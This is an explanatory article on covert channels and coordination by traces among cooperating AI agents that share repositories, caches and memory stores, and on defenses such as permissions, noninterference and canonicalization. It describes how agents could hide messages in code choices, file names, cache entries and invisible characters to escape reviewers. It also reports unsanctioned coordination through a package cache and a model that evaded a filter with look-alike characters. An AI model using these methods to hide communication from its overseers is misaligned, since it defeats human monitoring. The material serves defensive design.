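# Sanitizing, auditing and access-controlling shared state among cooperating AI agents

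## How shared files and stores let agents coordinate

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads files, runs programs, looks at the results and decides what to do next. Operators often run several agents at once on one job, and these agents usually share storage. Shared state is any data that one agent can change and another can observe. This includes a file's contents, name and timestamp, and whether the file exists at all. A shared store is a place that holds shared state, such as a code repository, a notes file, a package cache (which keeps copies of downloaded software) or a key-value database (which keeps each piece of data under a name).

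An operator may have good reasons to keep agents from communicating. One agent's check of another's work is more useful when the two have not talked. Agents that cannot talk should also find it harder to spread a mistake, or a plan to get around a rule. But switching off direct messages achieves little while the agents can still write to files or stores that other agents read.

Six coding agents working on one program might share a repository, which holds the source code and its full change history; a notes file, where they log what they have finished and what failed; and a build cache, which keeps compiled pieces of the program so that agents don't have to recompile them. If the operator forbids the agents to message one another but gives all six full read and write access to all three stores, each agent can still influence the other five through them. This makes 6 × 5 = 30 directed pairs,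 each with one writer and one reader. In general, n agents with full access form n(n − 1) such pairs.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a real project in which sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler and communicated only through a shared Git repository (Git is the standard program for tracking changes to code). Direct messages between them would have involved up to 240 sender-receiver pairs.

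### Two conditions for a channel

A store becomes a channel between two agents when one can change something in it and the other can observe the change and act on it. A log that one agent can write to but no other can open is therefore not a channel, and neither is a manual that every agent reads but none can edit.

Both conditions come from computer security. In 1983 Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, set out four minimum criteria for two programs to communicate through something stored. They must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource; the sender must be able to make that attribute change; the receiver must be able to detect the change; and some mechanism must start the exchange and keep its steps in order. To find candidates, Kemmerer drew up a table of every attribute against every operation and marked which operations modify the attribute and which reveal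 it. An attribute that nobody can modify, or nobody can detect, drops out. A rough version for the six agents looks like this:

| Store | What one agent can change | How another agent can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Code, comments, file names, descriptions and times of changes | Fetching the latest version, listing files, running the tests |
| Notes file | Text, order of entries, length | Opening the file, or checking its size |
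| Build cache | Which entries exist, their names and contents | Requesting an entry and seeing whether the cache returns one |

Most of these attributes would not ordinarily be called messages, but a channel needs very little. A lecture in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) gives an example in which two programs are not allowed to communicate but share a file system. The sender creates a file named either 0 or 1, then another named "send". The receiver waits for "send" to appear, notes which digit exists, and deletes the files, which signals the sender to go on to the next bit. All the files can be empty. A choice among N distinguishable possibilities carries log₂ N bits, so each round, with two possibilities, transmits one bit. An agent that can pick any of 1,024 names for a cache entry can pass ten bits with a single name.

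A program can also sometimes receive information through a file it has no permission to read. In another of the UC Davis examples, a program without clearance to see a secret file tries to create a file of the same name. If the attempt fails, that reveals that the secret file exists. A more privileged program can therefore signal to it by creating or not creating such files, even though the less privileged program never opens one.

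Kemmerer's requirement of a mechanism for starting and sequencing communication was hard for ordinary programs to meet, because programmers had to write matching code for both ends. Language models can meet it more easily, since one agent can leave a plain sentence that another understands the first time it reads it. The second agent still has to look at the right time. In an experiment at Tampere University, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) found that agents used one another's stored results without any hint that other agents existed, provided that they wrote those results down and later checked the store again (*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*).

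### Coordination by traces

Biologists call this sort of coordination stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared environment instead of messages sent to a recipient. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a nest. At first they drop mud more or less at random. A heap then prompts them to add more mud in the same place, so heaps grow into columns and the columns meet in arches. The workers do not direct one another. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* attributes most of the coordination to the nest structure, whose present shape triggers a building action that changes the shape and so triggers the next action.

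Heylighen's *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (2016) describes the general principle that work leaves a trace in the environment, which stimulates further work by the same agent or by others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as places where this happens among language-model agents. Writer and reader need not know of each other, and Heylighen notes that they need not be present at the same time, so a note can influence an agent that starts work a week after the note's author has stopped.

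The traces that agents leave for one another can be deliberate signals or simply the work itself. *Expert Assessment of Human-Human Stigmergy* (Parunak, 2005) illustrates both with footpaths, where people follow road signs but also the strip of grass that earlier walkers have worn bare. In Carlini's project, an agent signaled that it had claimed a task by writing a small text file into a folder of current tasks, and any agent that tried to claim the same task had to pick another. A half-finished function in the repository also guides the next agent, which sees what is missing and supplies it. If an operator deletes all the signals, this second kind of trace remains, because it is part of the code the team is producing.

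A trace also works regardless of who made it. Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount a 1978 experiment by Smith on a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest entrance in a fixed series of stages. Smith made a round hole in the neck of a partly built funnel. The wasp inspected the damage several times, then built a second complete funnel on top of the first, because the hole looked like the nest entrance that normally sets off construction. Unlike the wasp, a language model can weigh what it reads. But an agent that finds "parser finished, all tests pass" in the notes file often has no easy way to check it, so anyone who can write that line can redirect the work of the other five agents.

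### The confinement problem

Security researchers encountered the same mechanism as a way for data to leak. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing that data to anyone except the customer. In Lampson's examples, the service could write the data to a file in its owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner checks from time to time. It could hide information in the bill, which the owner must see. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect the slowdown.

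He sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information at all. The idea of a storage channel comes from this list: it is a route by which one process changes something stored and another learns from the change, against the system's policy. (Later writers, Kemmerer among them, count storage channels as covert too.)

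One of Lampson's examples shows that a service can leak information even with read-only access. Many systems stop a program from writing to a file while another program has it open for reading. The service can therefore open and close a file in a pattern that encodes bits, and the service's owner can recover them by repeatedly trying to write to the file. Lampson's remedy was to give the reader a private copy as soon as another program tries to write, so that the writer cannot tell whether anyone was reading.

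Having given that remedy, he treated storage channels as the easy part. He thought fairly simple techniques would close each one, and the main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage in the system. This is only partly true for AI agents. Finding every store has become harder, since a modern development environment has caches and logs that few people think of as places to write. He also assumed that the parties had no legitimate reason to share the storage. The six coding agents do have one, because the operator wants them to read each other's code and objects only to some of what might travel with it.

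### Permitted, open and hidden coordination

Whether a trace counts as a problem depends on the operator's rules. Kemmerer similarly argued that a channel between two programs is a concern only where they are not allowed to communicate directly. Three situations each call for different defenses.

In permitted collaboration, the agents use the store as the operator intends. One of the six fixes a bug, the others fetch the fix, and they learn from the notes file to avoid an approach that failed. The danger here is error, since a wrong note can mislead the other five agents. The operator mostly needs to know where the note came from and how to undo it.

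Anyone who looks can read open but unsanctioned notes, but the operator never agreed to them. For example, one agent might write in the notes file that a certain test is too strict and that everyone should skip it. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluation environments turned a shared package cache into a message board. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs an unintended episode of coordination on an outside wiki. Such coordination requires no skill at concealment. It goes unnoticed when nobody reads the place where it happens, so access limits and ordinary review both have a good chance of working against it.

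Hidden messages are harder, because a reviewer can read every word and find nothing wrong. Steganography means hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. Cryptographers explain it with the prisoners' problem, which dates from the early 1980s. Two accomplices in widely separated cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters, provided that his own trusties carry them and he reads them all, because he hopes to fool one prisoner with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners accept because they have no other way to coordinate. Their letters must seem innocent to the warden and carry a second meaning for each other, and they need a way to tell a genuine letter from one he has tampered with.

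For the six agents, the letters are commits (saved sets of changes to the code) and notes, and the warden is whoever reviews them. Code can easily carry a second meaning because many choices in writing it don't affect how the program runs. A programmer can call a counter `i` or `idx`, put two independent lines in either order, and end a comment with or without a full stop. Each choice between two equally good forms can carry one bit, so forty such choices in one commit can carry forty bits, enough for five characters of ordinary text.

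To hide messages in shared files, agents need a code that both know. Copies of the same model have an advantage in agreeing on one without messaging each other. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* cites work in which language models coordinated without any channel once experimenters told them that their counterparts ran the same model, though the ability declined beyond a few interchangeable agents. Settling on the same obvious answer is much easier than settling on a cipher, so this work makes a shared code conceivable but doesn't show that agents would find one. An overseer can read the files, which exposes messages written openly, or reword them in ways that keep their stated meaning and scramble anything hidden.

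### Why operators keep shared stores

The only sure way to close all thirty pairs is to remove the stores. Lampson considered an equivalent rule for his service, total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. He judged it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. A more ordinary objection for AI agents is that sharing makes them better at their job.

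*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sharing files improves agents' results. The researchers gave identical agents the same task and a shared directory, with no assigned roles and no coordinator, and compared each team with the best result from the same number of agents working alone. One task was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games that come without instructions. Teams of five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 cleared a game in 8.0% of trials on average, against 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team took 33 independent agents. In one game, all 64 solo attempts failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Newer models do well on this benchmark, so the researchers chose a weaker one to make the effect of sharing visible. On a longer task, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours compressing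 a program that recognizes handwritten digits. They reduced it to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

Sharing helps only under some conditions. On the games, independent agents did better with budgets of up to about 400,000 output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) per agent, because coordinating takes effort before it improves results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the available feedback may not reliably rank partial solutions, two sharing agents did not beat two separate attempts. Park and colleagues think that teams gain when agents build on one another's verified progress. If so, an operator whose agents have little time, or no trustworthy measure of progress, could give up the store and lose very little.

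Long coding projects are rarely in that position. Each agent in Carlini's team began its session in a fresh container (a sealed-off working environment) with no context, and relied on progress files to learn the state of the project. Without those files, an agent would not know what it or the other agents had already done. Giving each agent a private working copy of the code helps prevent collisions, but according to course slides from UT Austin, such isolation "does not fix task coupling". If one agent's module depends on another's, the agents still have to share information.

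Lipner, quoted in slides from Portland State University (2007), was more hopeful in 1975. He wrote that designers could close storage channels with minimal loss of efficiency, and that only timing channels would require unreasonable sacrifices to close. But he had in mind systems that could deny access to the storage. When the shared data is the agents' work, the operator has to let most of it through and interfere with the rest.

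### Where a defense can act

An operator who keeps the store can defend it in five ways. The first is to limit which agents can change or see each part of the store before anything is written, often by using namespaces, which are separate regions that only named agents can see or change. This is the only defense that lowers the count of thirty pairs. The second is to rewrite content to remove free choices in how it is written, either by canonicalization, which uses fixed rules to turn all equivalent ways of writing something into one standard form, or by paraphrasing, in which a model rewords text while keeping its meaning. The third is to record the provenance of each entry, which is who or what produced it, when, and from which inputs. The fourth is to have a monitor review the diff, which is the exact difference between a stored item before and after a change. A monitor is a person or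 model that reads agents' activity and can raise an alarm or block an action. The fifth is to reset the store to an empty or previously approved state, which stops an old entry from influencing any agent that has not yet read it.

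## Restricting who can write and who can read

Permissions apply before an agent writes anything. Write permission lets an agent change the contents of a store, and read permission lets it see them. An operator can grant either without the other, for a whole store or one namespace in it. In a single-writer store, one agent has write permission and the rest can only read. In an append-only store, agents can add entries but cannot change or delete existing ones.

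An append-only store has as many channels as an ordinary one, since other agents can observe every new entry, but it prevents agents from erasing their own entries or overwriting anyone else's. Namespaces and single writers remove channels. If the operator of the six coding agents splits every store into two namespaces with three agents each, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 of the 30 directed pairs remain. Giving each agent a private namespace leaves none. A single-writer store leaves five pairs, from the writer to each of the other agents, or n − 1 of the n(n − 1) pairs among n agents.

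### Relaying through the single writer

The other five agents still have to hand in their work. Suppose each has a folder that only it can write to and only the writer can read. That adds five pairs, for a total of ten. If the writer then copies a sentence from one worker's folder into the shared notes, the other four workers can read it. This creates 5 × 4 = 20 routes between workers through the writer, so information can again travel across all thirty pairs.

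The operator still benefits, because everything that passes between workers now goes through a single point. How much this helps depends on what handles the submissions there. A language model that summarizes them may pass on things it shouldn't. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker who could only send queries to an agent planted lasting malicious records in its memory. Similarly, a worker that can influence what the writer records has little need for its own write permission.

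Replacing the writer with a simple program is safer. If the program accepts only a task number from 1 to 32 and the word "passed" or "failed", each report carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, not counting any information in its timing. But then the workers can't explain why a task failed.

### Levels of secrecy and trust

For more complicated arrangements, the best-known rules come from military computing. The Bell–LaPadula model, which Rushby (1986) restates in modern notation in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, protects secrets by giving every program and file a level of secrecy. A program may read files at its own level or below and write to files at its own level or above. The ban on writing downward stops a program from reading a secret and copying it into a file that anyone can open.

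Biba's model reverses both rules to protect data from corruption. Its levels stand for trustworthiness. A program may read only at its own level or above and write only at its own level or below, so less trustworthy data cannot flow into more trustworthy data.

Suppose three of the six agents write code and three write hidden tests for it, and the operator doesn't want the coders to tailor their code to the tests. Under Bell–LaPadula, the operator puts the testers at the higher level. This removes the 3 × 3 = 9 pairs from testers to coders and leaves the other 21. The testers can read all the code, but they can't report bugs to the coders.

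Biba's rules instead protect trusted agents from unreliable information. If two of the agents browse the web, they may bring back false or malicious text, so the operator gives them a low level of trust. They can't write to files that the others rely on, and the others can't read their notes. The team can't use what they find until someone vets the notes and raises their trust level. If the operator applied both models with a single ranking of agents, each agent could read and write only at its own level.

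Both models therefore need exceptions in practice. Designers often supplied them through "trusted processes", programs allowed to break the general policy. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered it unnecessarily dangerous to leave such programs unrestricted and wanted a precise policy for each one. The same advice applies to an agent that vets notes or merges everyone's code.

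### Noninterference as the exact standard

Rules about reading and writing can also fail when every program obeys them. Kemmerer describes a case, much like Lampson's file-locking example, in which a program that may only read a file signals to one that may only write to it.

Goguen and Meseguer therefore defined security by what users can observe. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. To make this exact, they treated the system as a machine that carries out commands one at a time. Let w be a list of commands in order, with the user who gave each one, and let view(B, w) be what agent B sees after the machine has carried out the list. Agent A does not interfere with agent B if

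view(B, w) = view(B, w without A's commands)

for every possible list w. In other words, the operator could strike A's commands from the record and replay the rest, and B would see exactly the same thing.

This is a demanding standard. A interferes with B if B can't create a file because A has already used the name, or if A's files reduce the free space that B can see. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that did not exist at the start. If other users' commands are not to interfere with B, B must always be told that the file does not exist, whatever those users have done since. To meet this standard, an agent's store can answer a forbidden request with "not found" but not with "permission denied", which would reveal that the requested item exists.

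The standard covers only what the model includes in a user's view, so a store can meet it and still leak information through response times that the designer left out of the model. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude what users can infer from information they are allowed to have.

The definition also misses relayed messages, because it holds every other agent's commands fixed. If the single writer reads a worker's note and types the same sentence into the shared file, that sentence stays in the record when the operator strikes out the worker's commands, so the store passes the test even though the message got through. Goguen and Meseguer knew that A can interfere with B, and B with C, without A interfering with C, and later researchers worked on policies that allow information to move only through a chosen intermediary. Reid, in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*,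 regards a 1992 SRI report as the accepted extension to such cases. But no formal model of a store can determine whether a language model acting as the intermediary will pass something on.

### Finding channels with a matrix

Noninterference is hard to verify in a real development environment because nobody has a complete model of every tool. Kemmerer's shared resource matrix is a more practical way to look for breaches, and it can start from a plain description of the system.

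The first step is to list every shared resource and break it into attributes. One agent might be able to tell only that a file exists, while another can see its size, so UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels* gives existence and size separate rows. The second step is to list every operation that an agent can perform. The third is to mark the table with R where an operation reveals an attribute and M where it modifies one. In a written description, words such as "if" and "checks" usually indicate an R, and words such as "set" and "replace" an M.

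Suppose the operator has given each of the six agents a private folder for source code. Every agent can still list the file names in all the folders, and all six share one build cache. Each build checks the cache for an existing entry and adds one if there is none. Like many build caches, it names each entry with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the source text.

| Attribute | Save own file | Read own file | List all folders | Build own code | List cache |
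|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | M | R | | R | R* |
| File names | M | R | R | R | R* |
| Names of cache entries | | | | R, M | R |
| Contents of cache entries | | | | R, M | R* |

The starred entries come from the fourth step, which adds indirect references. Listing the cache reveals the names of its entries. Building changes those names and uses file contents, file names and existing cache entries. Listing the cache may therefore reveal something about all three, so each gets an R in the last column. Kemmerer repeated this step until no new marks appeared.

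The fifth step is to examine each row that contains both an R and an M and choose among four verdicts. The sender and receiver may be the same agent, as when an agent reads its own file. The two agents may already have a permitted channel between them, so another adds nothing. The operation may reveal nothing useful. Otherwise there is a potential channel, and this table has several. For example, an agent can put a message in a file name, which the other five can list. An agent can also build a piece of code, which creates a cache entry that another agent can detect from the listing or from an unusually quick build of the same code.

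The entry for file contents is starred because one agent can check a guess about another's source file without opening it. If it guesses the exact text, it can compute the fingerprint and find it in the cache. Two agents with the same set of prepared files could therefore signal to each other by choosing which file to build.

The last step is to measure how much each channel can carry and then block it, add noise or ignore it. Early users of Kemmerer's method applied it to a secure network front end and found channels that typically carried 20 bits per second and at worst 5,000. The designers then changed the system to block or slow these channels. Even the typical rate would be plenty for language models, since it amounts to 72,000 bits an hour, or about 9,000 characters of plain text.

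Kemmerer did not promise that the matrix would find every channel. A written description omits details that appear only in working code, such as what happens when a table fills up. According to UT Austin's slides, the method applies only to storage channels. Kemmerer did work through one timing channel by adding a clock to the matrix, but he assumed that only one process runs at a time, and agents usually run concurrently. The matrix also cannot cover a store that nobody listed.

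### An experiment with shared and private stores

Abrahamsson and colleagues tested which of the actions that the matrix shows to be possible agents actually take with a store that nobody has described as shared. They also tested what happens when an operator actually separates the store. Each trial, or "world", had four agents running the same model. Two each received half of an arithmetic problem, and the other two received problems they could solve alone. In one world, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and its partner had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to submit the product, 1,326, but neither was given the other's number.

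Each agent had up to 20 steps. At each step it could list the keys in a key-value store, read an entry, write one, or submit its answer. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, for saving intermediate results, and never mentioned other agents. Entries did not show which agent wrote them. The researchers counted how often an agent read an entry whose current value came from another agent (cross-agent access) and how often both partners submitted the right answer (joint success).

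They ran nine models from three companies, usually in 50 worlds each. To check the results, a second researcher rebuilt the environment from written instructions, without access to the original. The table gives both sets of results for the original prompts, as counts out of valid worlds. In most of the excluded worlds, a partner's replies did not fit the required format.

| Model | Access, first version | Joint success, first version | Access, second version | Joint success, second version |
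|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | too few valid | too few valid |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
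| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The low scores at the bottom mostly reflect a failure to write anything down, rather than respect for boundaries. The partners in the Gemini 3.7 Flash worlds saved no intermediate result in any of the 100 worlds in the first version, so there was nothing to find. Across all models, in 493 of the 501 worlds where a listing showed an agent someone else's entry, the agent went on to read another agent's entry. When the researchers put the partner's value in the store beforehand, all four models they tried, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, used it almost every time. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that hasn't read other agents' entries will leave them alone when they are available.

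In a follow-up in early November 2026, the researchers gave each agent its own namespace without changing the prompts or tools. Joint success for GPT-6 Astra fell from 49 of 50 worlds to 0 in the first version, and from 47 to 0 in the second. The agents could not tell that anything had changed. They still saved their results in every world and kept looking for a value that could no longer arrive. They also used the store more than before, with 8.5 operations per agent in the second version, compared with 5.3 when it was shared.

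The zeros were close to inevitable, since the partner's number was available nowhere else and could otherwise only be guessed. They show that the store was the channel, but they are weaker evidence about namespaces in real systems, because this store had no timestamps, caches or size limits that could leak information from one namespace to another.

Cross-agent access also depended heavily on the prompt, which normally included the words "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers removed that clause but left the store shared, GPT-6 Astra's cross-agent access fell from 50 of 50 worlds to 1 of 50 in both versions. Every agent still looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty. In the first version, 99 of 100 partners looked again after the other had written when the prompt included the clause, and none did without it. Agents also saved results less often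 without the clause, with a partner doing so in only 28 worlds instead of all 50.

Such wording is an unreliable defense because "check your work" is among the most ordinary instructions for an agent, and a user could restore it without thinking about channels. The effect also varied by model. GPT-5.4 mini's access fell from 33 to 11 of 50 in the first version, but the second version showed no effect in the worlds left after the model's many formatting errors.

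These results come from short arithmetic problems with four agents and 20 steps. The task text named both halves of the calculation, for example C_A and C_B, so partners could use those names for their entries. In the first version, 396 of 615 cross-agent reads used a name from the task. On a real project, agents would have to find each other's entries under less predictable names, though they would also have far more time. The agents in a world were always copies of one model, and they had no reason to hide what they were doing or to get around a restriction. They also saved their results about as often in private stores as in shared ones, which suggests that they were keeping notes for themselves. The experiment doesn't test how well separation works against agents that are trying to communicate.

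Namespaces also prevent agents from accidentally overwriting each other's entries. In one world, two agents with unrelated problems both saved a result as "eighth_term", and the second value, 77, replaced the first, 52. The first agent noticed the error and still submitted the right answer. When the second researcher tried different prompts, GPT-5 nano often chose names such as "calc" and "temp". In 61 of its 76 cross-agent reads under those prompts, an agent went back to its own entry and found another agent's value there.

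### Permission systems for agent memory

Developers have begun to build permissions into the long-term memory that groups of agents share. *AIM* (2026) describes a system that enforces these permissions in the search index, so that a search cannot return another user's private entries. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) proposes moving access and filtering from individual applications into a common system service. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, covers finer controls, such as permissions on single fields of a record and routing that shows each agent only the memory its role requires. All of these depend on correct labels, because a rule about private entries won't protect an entry that someone has marked as shared by mistake.

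A service may also fail to enforce its access rules on every request. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) report finding this flaw when they tested their own commercial service, MemClaw. It sorts each customer's agents into groups called fleets and gives each agent a trust level from 0 to 3. An agent needs level 2 to read another fleet's entries. But when an agent requested an entry by its identification number, the service identified the agent and then checked only that it belonged to the right customer, so a level-1 agent could read an entry from another fleet. The developers fixed this within a day. In a new test, the service refused all 36 such requests from level-1 agents and granted all 36 from level-2 agents. It now answers a forbidden request with "not found", as noninterference requires.

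Of 164 searches for entries outside the searcher's scope, 72 returned the entry, and 4 of 28 legitimate searches missed theirs. These searches used a credential valid for the customer's whole account, so the results show that the fleet filter was unreliable, but not what an agent with its own restricted credential would have seen. In a separate test, none of 80 searches from outside a fleet found its entries. Permissions have to be enforced on every path to the data, including search. Agents also need their own credentials, because agents that share one, as in OpenAI's package store, look like a single user.

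The same tests give some idea of how much delay and administrative work access controls add. Under load, the median write took 1.8 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 19. Most of that delay probably comes from processing rather than permission checks, because the service finishes processing each entry before it confirms the write, so that other agents can find it at once. The administrative burden was clearer. An agent needed trust level 3, the highest, to transfer an entry to another agent, even one in its own fleet, so the operator has to give ordinary agents broad powers or call in an administrator for routine handovers. Margalit and colleagues argue for a lower threshold within a fleet. They had no other system to compare with, and an independent test would carry more weight.

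*GateMem* (2026) measured the loss of useful information more directly. In this benchmark, an assistant with a shared memory answers questions from people with different rights, such as the staff and relatives of a patient. The paper compared a plain memory search with one that also took account of who was asking and what the policy allowed. With GPT-5.4 on the medical cases, the policy-aware search cut access violations from 25.0% to 10.9%, but the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answered properly fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. Some of the lost answers were needless refusals, and others were lost because the search had filtered out evidence that the assistant needed. On the office cases, however, violations fell from 29.8% to 19.9% and the share of legitimate questions answered properly rose slightly, from 74.0% to 76.0%.

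The benchmark's best medical result, 91.4% useful answers with 10.4% violations, came from putting the whole history in the model's prompt and letting the model select what to disclose. This design may be reasonable for an assistant that answers people, but it doesn't isolate agents from each other, because an agent that has read another agent's note can act on it without repeating it. The restriction therefore has to apply before the note reaches the model.

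### Traces of permitted work

The main weakness of permissions is that agents need some of them to do their work, and using those can leave traces that other agents see. This can happen even when every label and check is correct. For example, an agent has to compile its code, which adds entries to the shared build cache. According to Abrahamsson and colleagues, the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident noticed one another through the paths that others had fetched in a shared package cache. An operator can't simply withdraw the right to fetch packages, because many programs won't build without them.

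The operator can instead try to keep ordinary use from leaving traces that other agents can see. Each agent could have its own cache, though the same code might then be compiled up to six times. Or the operator could fill a shared cache in advance and make it read-only, so that requests don't change it, but an agent that needs a missing package must then wait for someone to approve it. Listings can omit other agents' file names and times, but an error message or a storage limit may still reveal them. These measures are most useful when the agents don't need to share anything, such as when they independently review the same code.

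A team building one program can't separate its members that thoroughly. Two agents working on the parser need to write to the same files and read each other's changes, and an agent allowed to fix a bug there can also choose how to write the fix.

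## Rewriting content by fixed rules and by paraphrase

Agents that have to edit the same files always have some freedom in how they write them. An operator can remove much of that freedom by rewriting each entry before any other agent reads it. Canonicalization rewrites entries by fixed rules, such as putting the fields in alphabetical order, while paraphrasing uses a language model.

The two methods differ in how they treat entries that mean the same thing. Write c(x) for the rewritten form of entry x. A rule is a canonicalization if it meets two conditions:

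- c(x) is equivalent to x.
- c(x) = c(y) whenever x and y are equivalent.

The second condition prevents a reader who sees only c(x) from telling which of the equivalent versions the writer chose. Paraphrasing aims to meet the first condition but does not guarantee the second. Paraphrases of two notes with the same meaning may be worded differently, and the difference may reflect something in the originals.

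Residual capacity is the amount of information, in bits, that can still pass through content after rewriting.

Neither method works if other agents can read the original. A Git repository keeps earlier versions in its history, where any agent can fetch them, so the rewriting has to happen before the commit reaches the shared copy.

### Active wardens

In the prisoners' problem, a warden who only reads the letters is passive, and one who alters them is active. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn describe mail censors who deleted innocent-looking sentences, and sometimes whole paragraphs, at random. The censors could break a hidden message without finding it, but they also deleted sentences from honest letters.

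*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) describes a more careful kind of interference, meant to stop attackers from slipping past security monitors. Computers send data over the internet in packets, and an attacker can send ambiguous packets that the monitor interprets one way and the destination computer another. The paper's "traffic normalizer" sits in the path of incoming traffic and rewrites packets to remove such ambiguities. An ordinary program doing this handled 100,000 packets a second when copying from memory to memory, so applying fixed rules can take very little computation. The main trade-off was that normalizing a packet feature could interfere with legitimate uses of it at either end of the connection.

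In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) applied this approach to hidden messages. They distinguished structured carriers, such as packets, whose parts have objectively defined meanings, from unstructured ones, such as images. A warden can add faint noise to a photograph without bothering viewers, but noise can break a packet, so they used the protocol specification to find what a warden could safely change in packets. They also wrote software that hid messages in network traffic, and a warden that stopped it.

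Minimal requisite fidelity is the level of interference that leaves content accurate enough for its legitimate users but not accurate enough for a hidden message to survive. For images, the level depends on human perception. For packets, the specification can give high assurance that a warden, which rewrites all traffic whether or not it looks suspicious, has completely eliminated certain channels. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team was developing such wardens, explained on its website that a system that waits to detect an attack may respond after the damage has occurred.

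A shared store contains both structured and unstructured carriers. A settings file is structured, and the program that loads it determines which differences matter. A notes file is mostly unstructured. Code is a mixture, since the programming language defines what each statement does but the writer chooses the names and comments.

### Fixed rules for files and records

Four kinds of rule cover most of what agents write in a structured form:

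| Rule | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Character normalization | Invisible characters, different encodings of one character | Choice of words |
| Code formatter | Spacing, indentation, line breaks | Names, comments, order of statements |
| Sorted keys | Order of named fields | The values in the fields |
| Restricted schema | Free text and extra fields | Choice among permitted values |

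Character normalization matters because two texts can look identical but contain different characters. A sender could hide 100 bits in a 100-word text by adding or omitting an invisible character after each word. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model, trained to solve problems while avoiding a filter on certain characters, learned to use look-alikes such as a full-width H. One standard form of Unicode normalization turns that H back into an ordinary one, but it does not merge the Latin letter a with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, because they belong to different alphabets. An operator can add a rule for such pairs, but it would corrupt legitimate Russian text.

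A typical code formatter doesn't change the names of counters or the order of independent lines, so an agent can still choose both. But if the build cache formats the code before computing an entry's fingerprint, an agent can no longer create a new entry name just by adding a space.

Suppose a settings file has ten named fields, and the program that loads it ignores their order. An agent can arrange them in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so the order can carry log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits. Sorting the names alphabetically leaves one arrangement and removes all 21.8 bits.

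Suppose one of the fields is a timeout, which can be any whole number of seconds from 30 to 60, and all 31 settings work equally well. The choice can carry log₂ 31 ≈ 5 bits, and sorting removes none of them. If all ten fields had 31 valid settings, about 50 of the original 71 or so bits would remain after sorting. The operator could remove the rest only by taking the decisions away from the agents, for example by fixing every timeout at 30 seconds. That does no harm if the settings are equivalent, but it makes the program worse if the best timeout depends on something the agent has learned about the program.

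A restricted schema applies this idea to a whole entry by listing the permitted fields and values, as in the six-bit report form that workers send to the single writer. Operators can also apply it to file metadata. Rounding a file's timestamp down to the hour prevents an agent from encoding up to 11.8 bits in the choice among 3,600 seconds, unless another agent is watching when the file arrives.

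### Early tests of paraphrasing

No specification defines which wordings of a note or explanation are equivalent, so an operator who wants to rewrite one needs something that can interpret language. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. In each trial, an encoder answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser reworded the answer, and a decoder that knew the hiding scheme tried to recover the bits. An automated judge also scored the answers before and after paraphrasing to check whether their quality had dropped. The questions were about 250 general instructions and about 250 math problems.

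The researchers built the hiding schemes themselves and let the schemes use language models without limit, which they expected to overstate what the models of the time could do unaided. They chose a weaker model as the paraphraser because a strong one might recognize a hidden message and preserve it. In most experiments, GPT-3.5 reworded GPT-4's output. The weaker model should be unable to read the hidden message, but it still has to understand the answer well enough to reword it.

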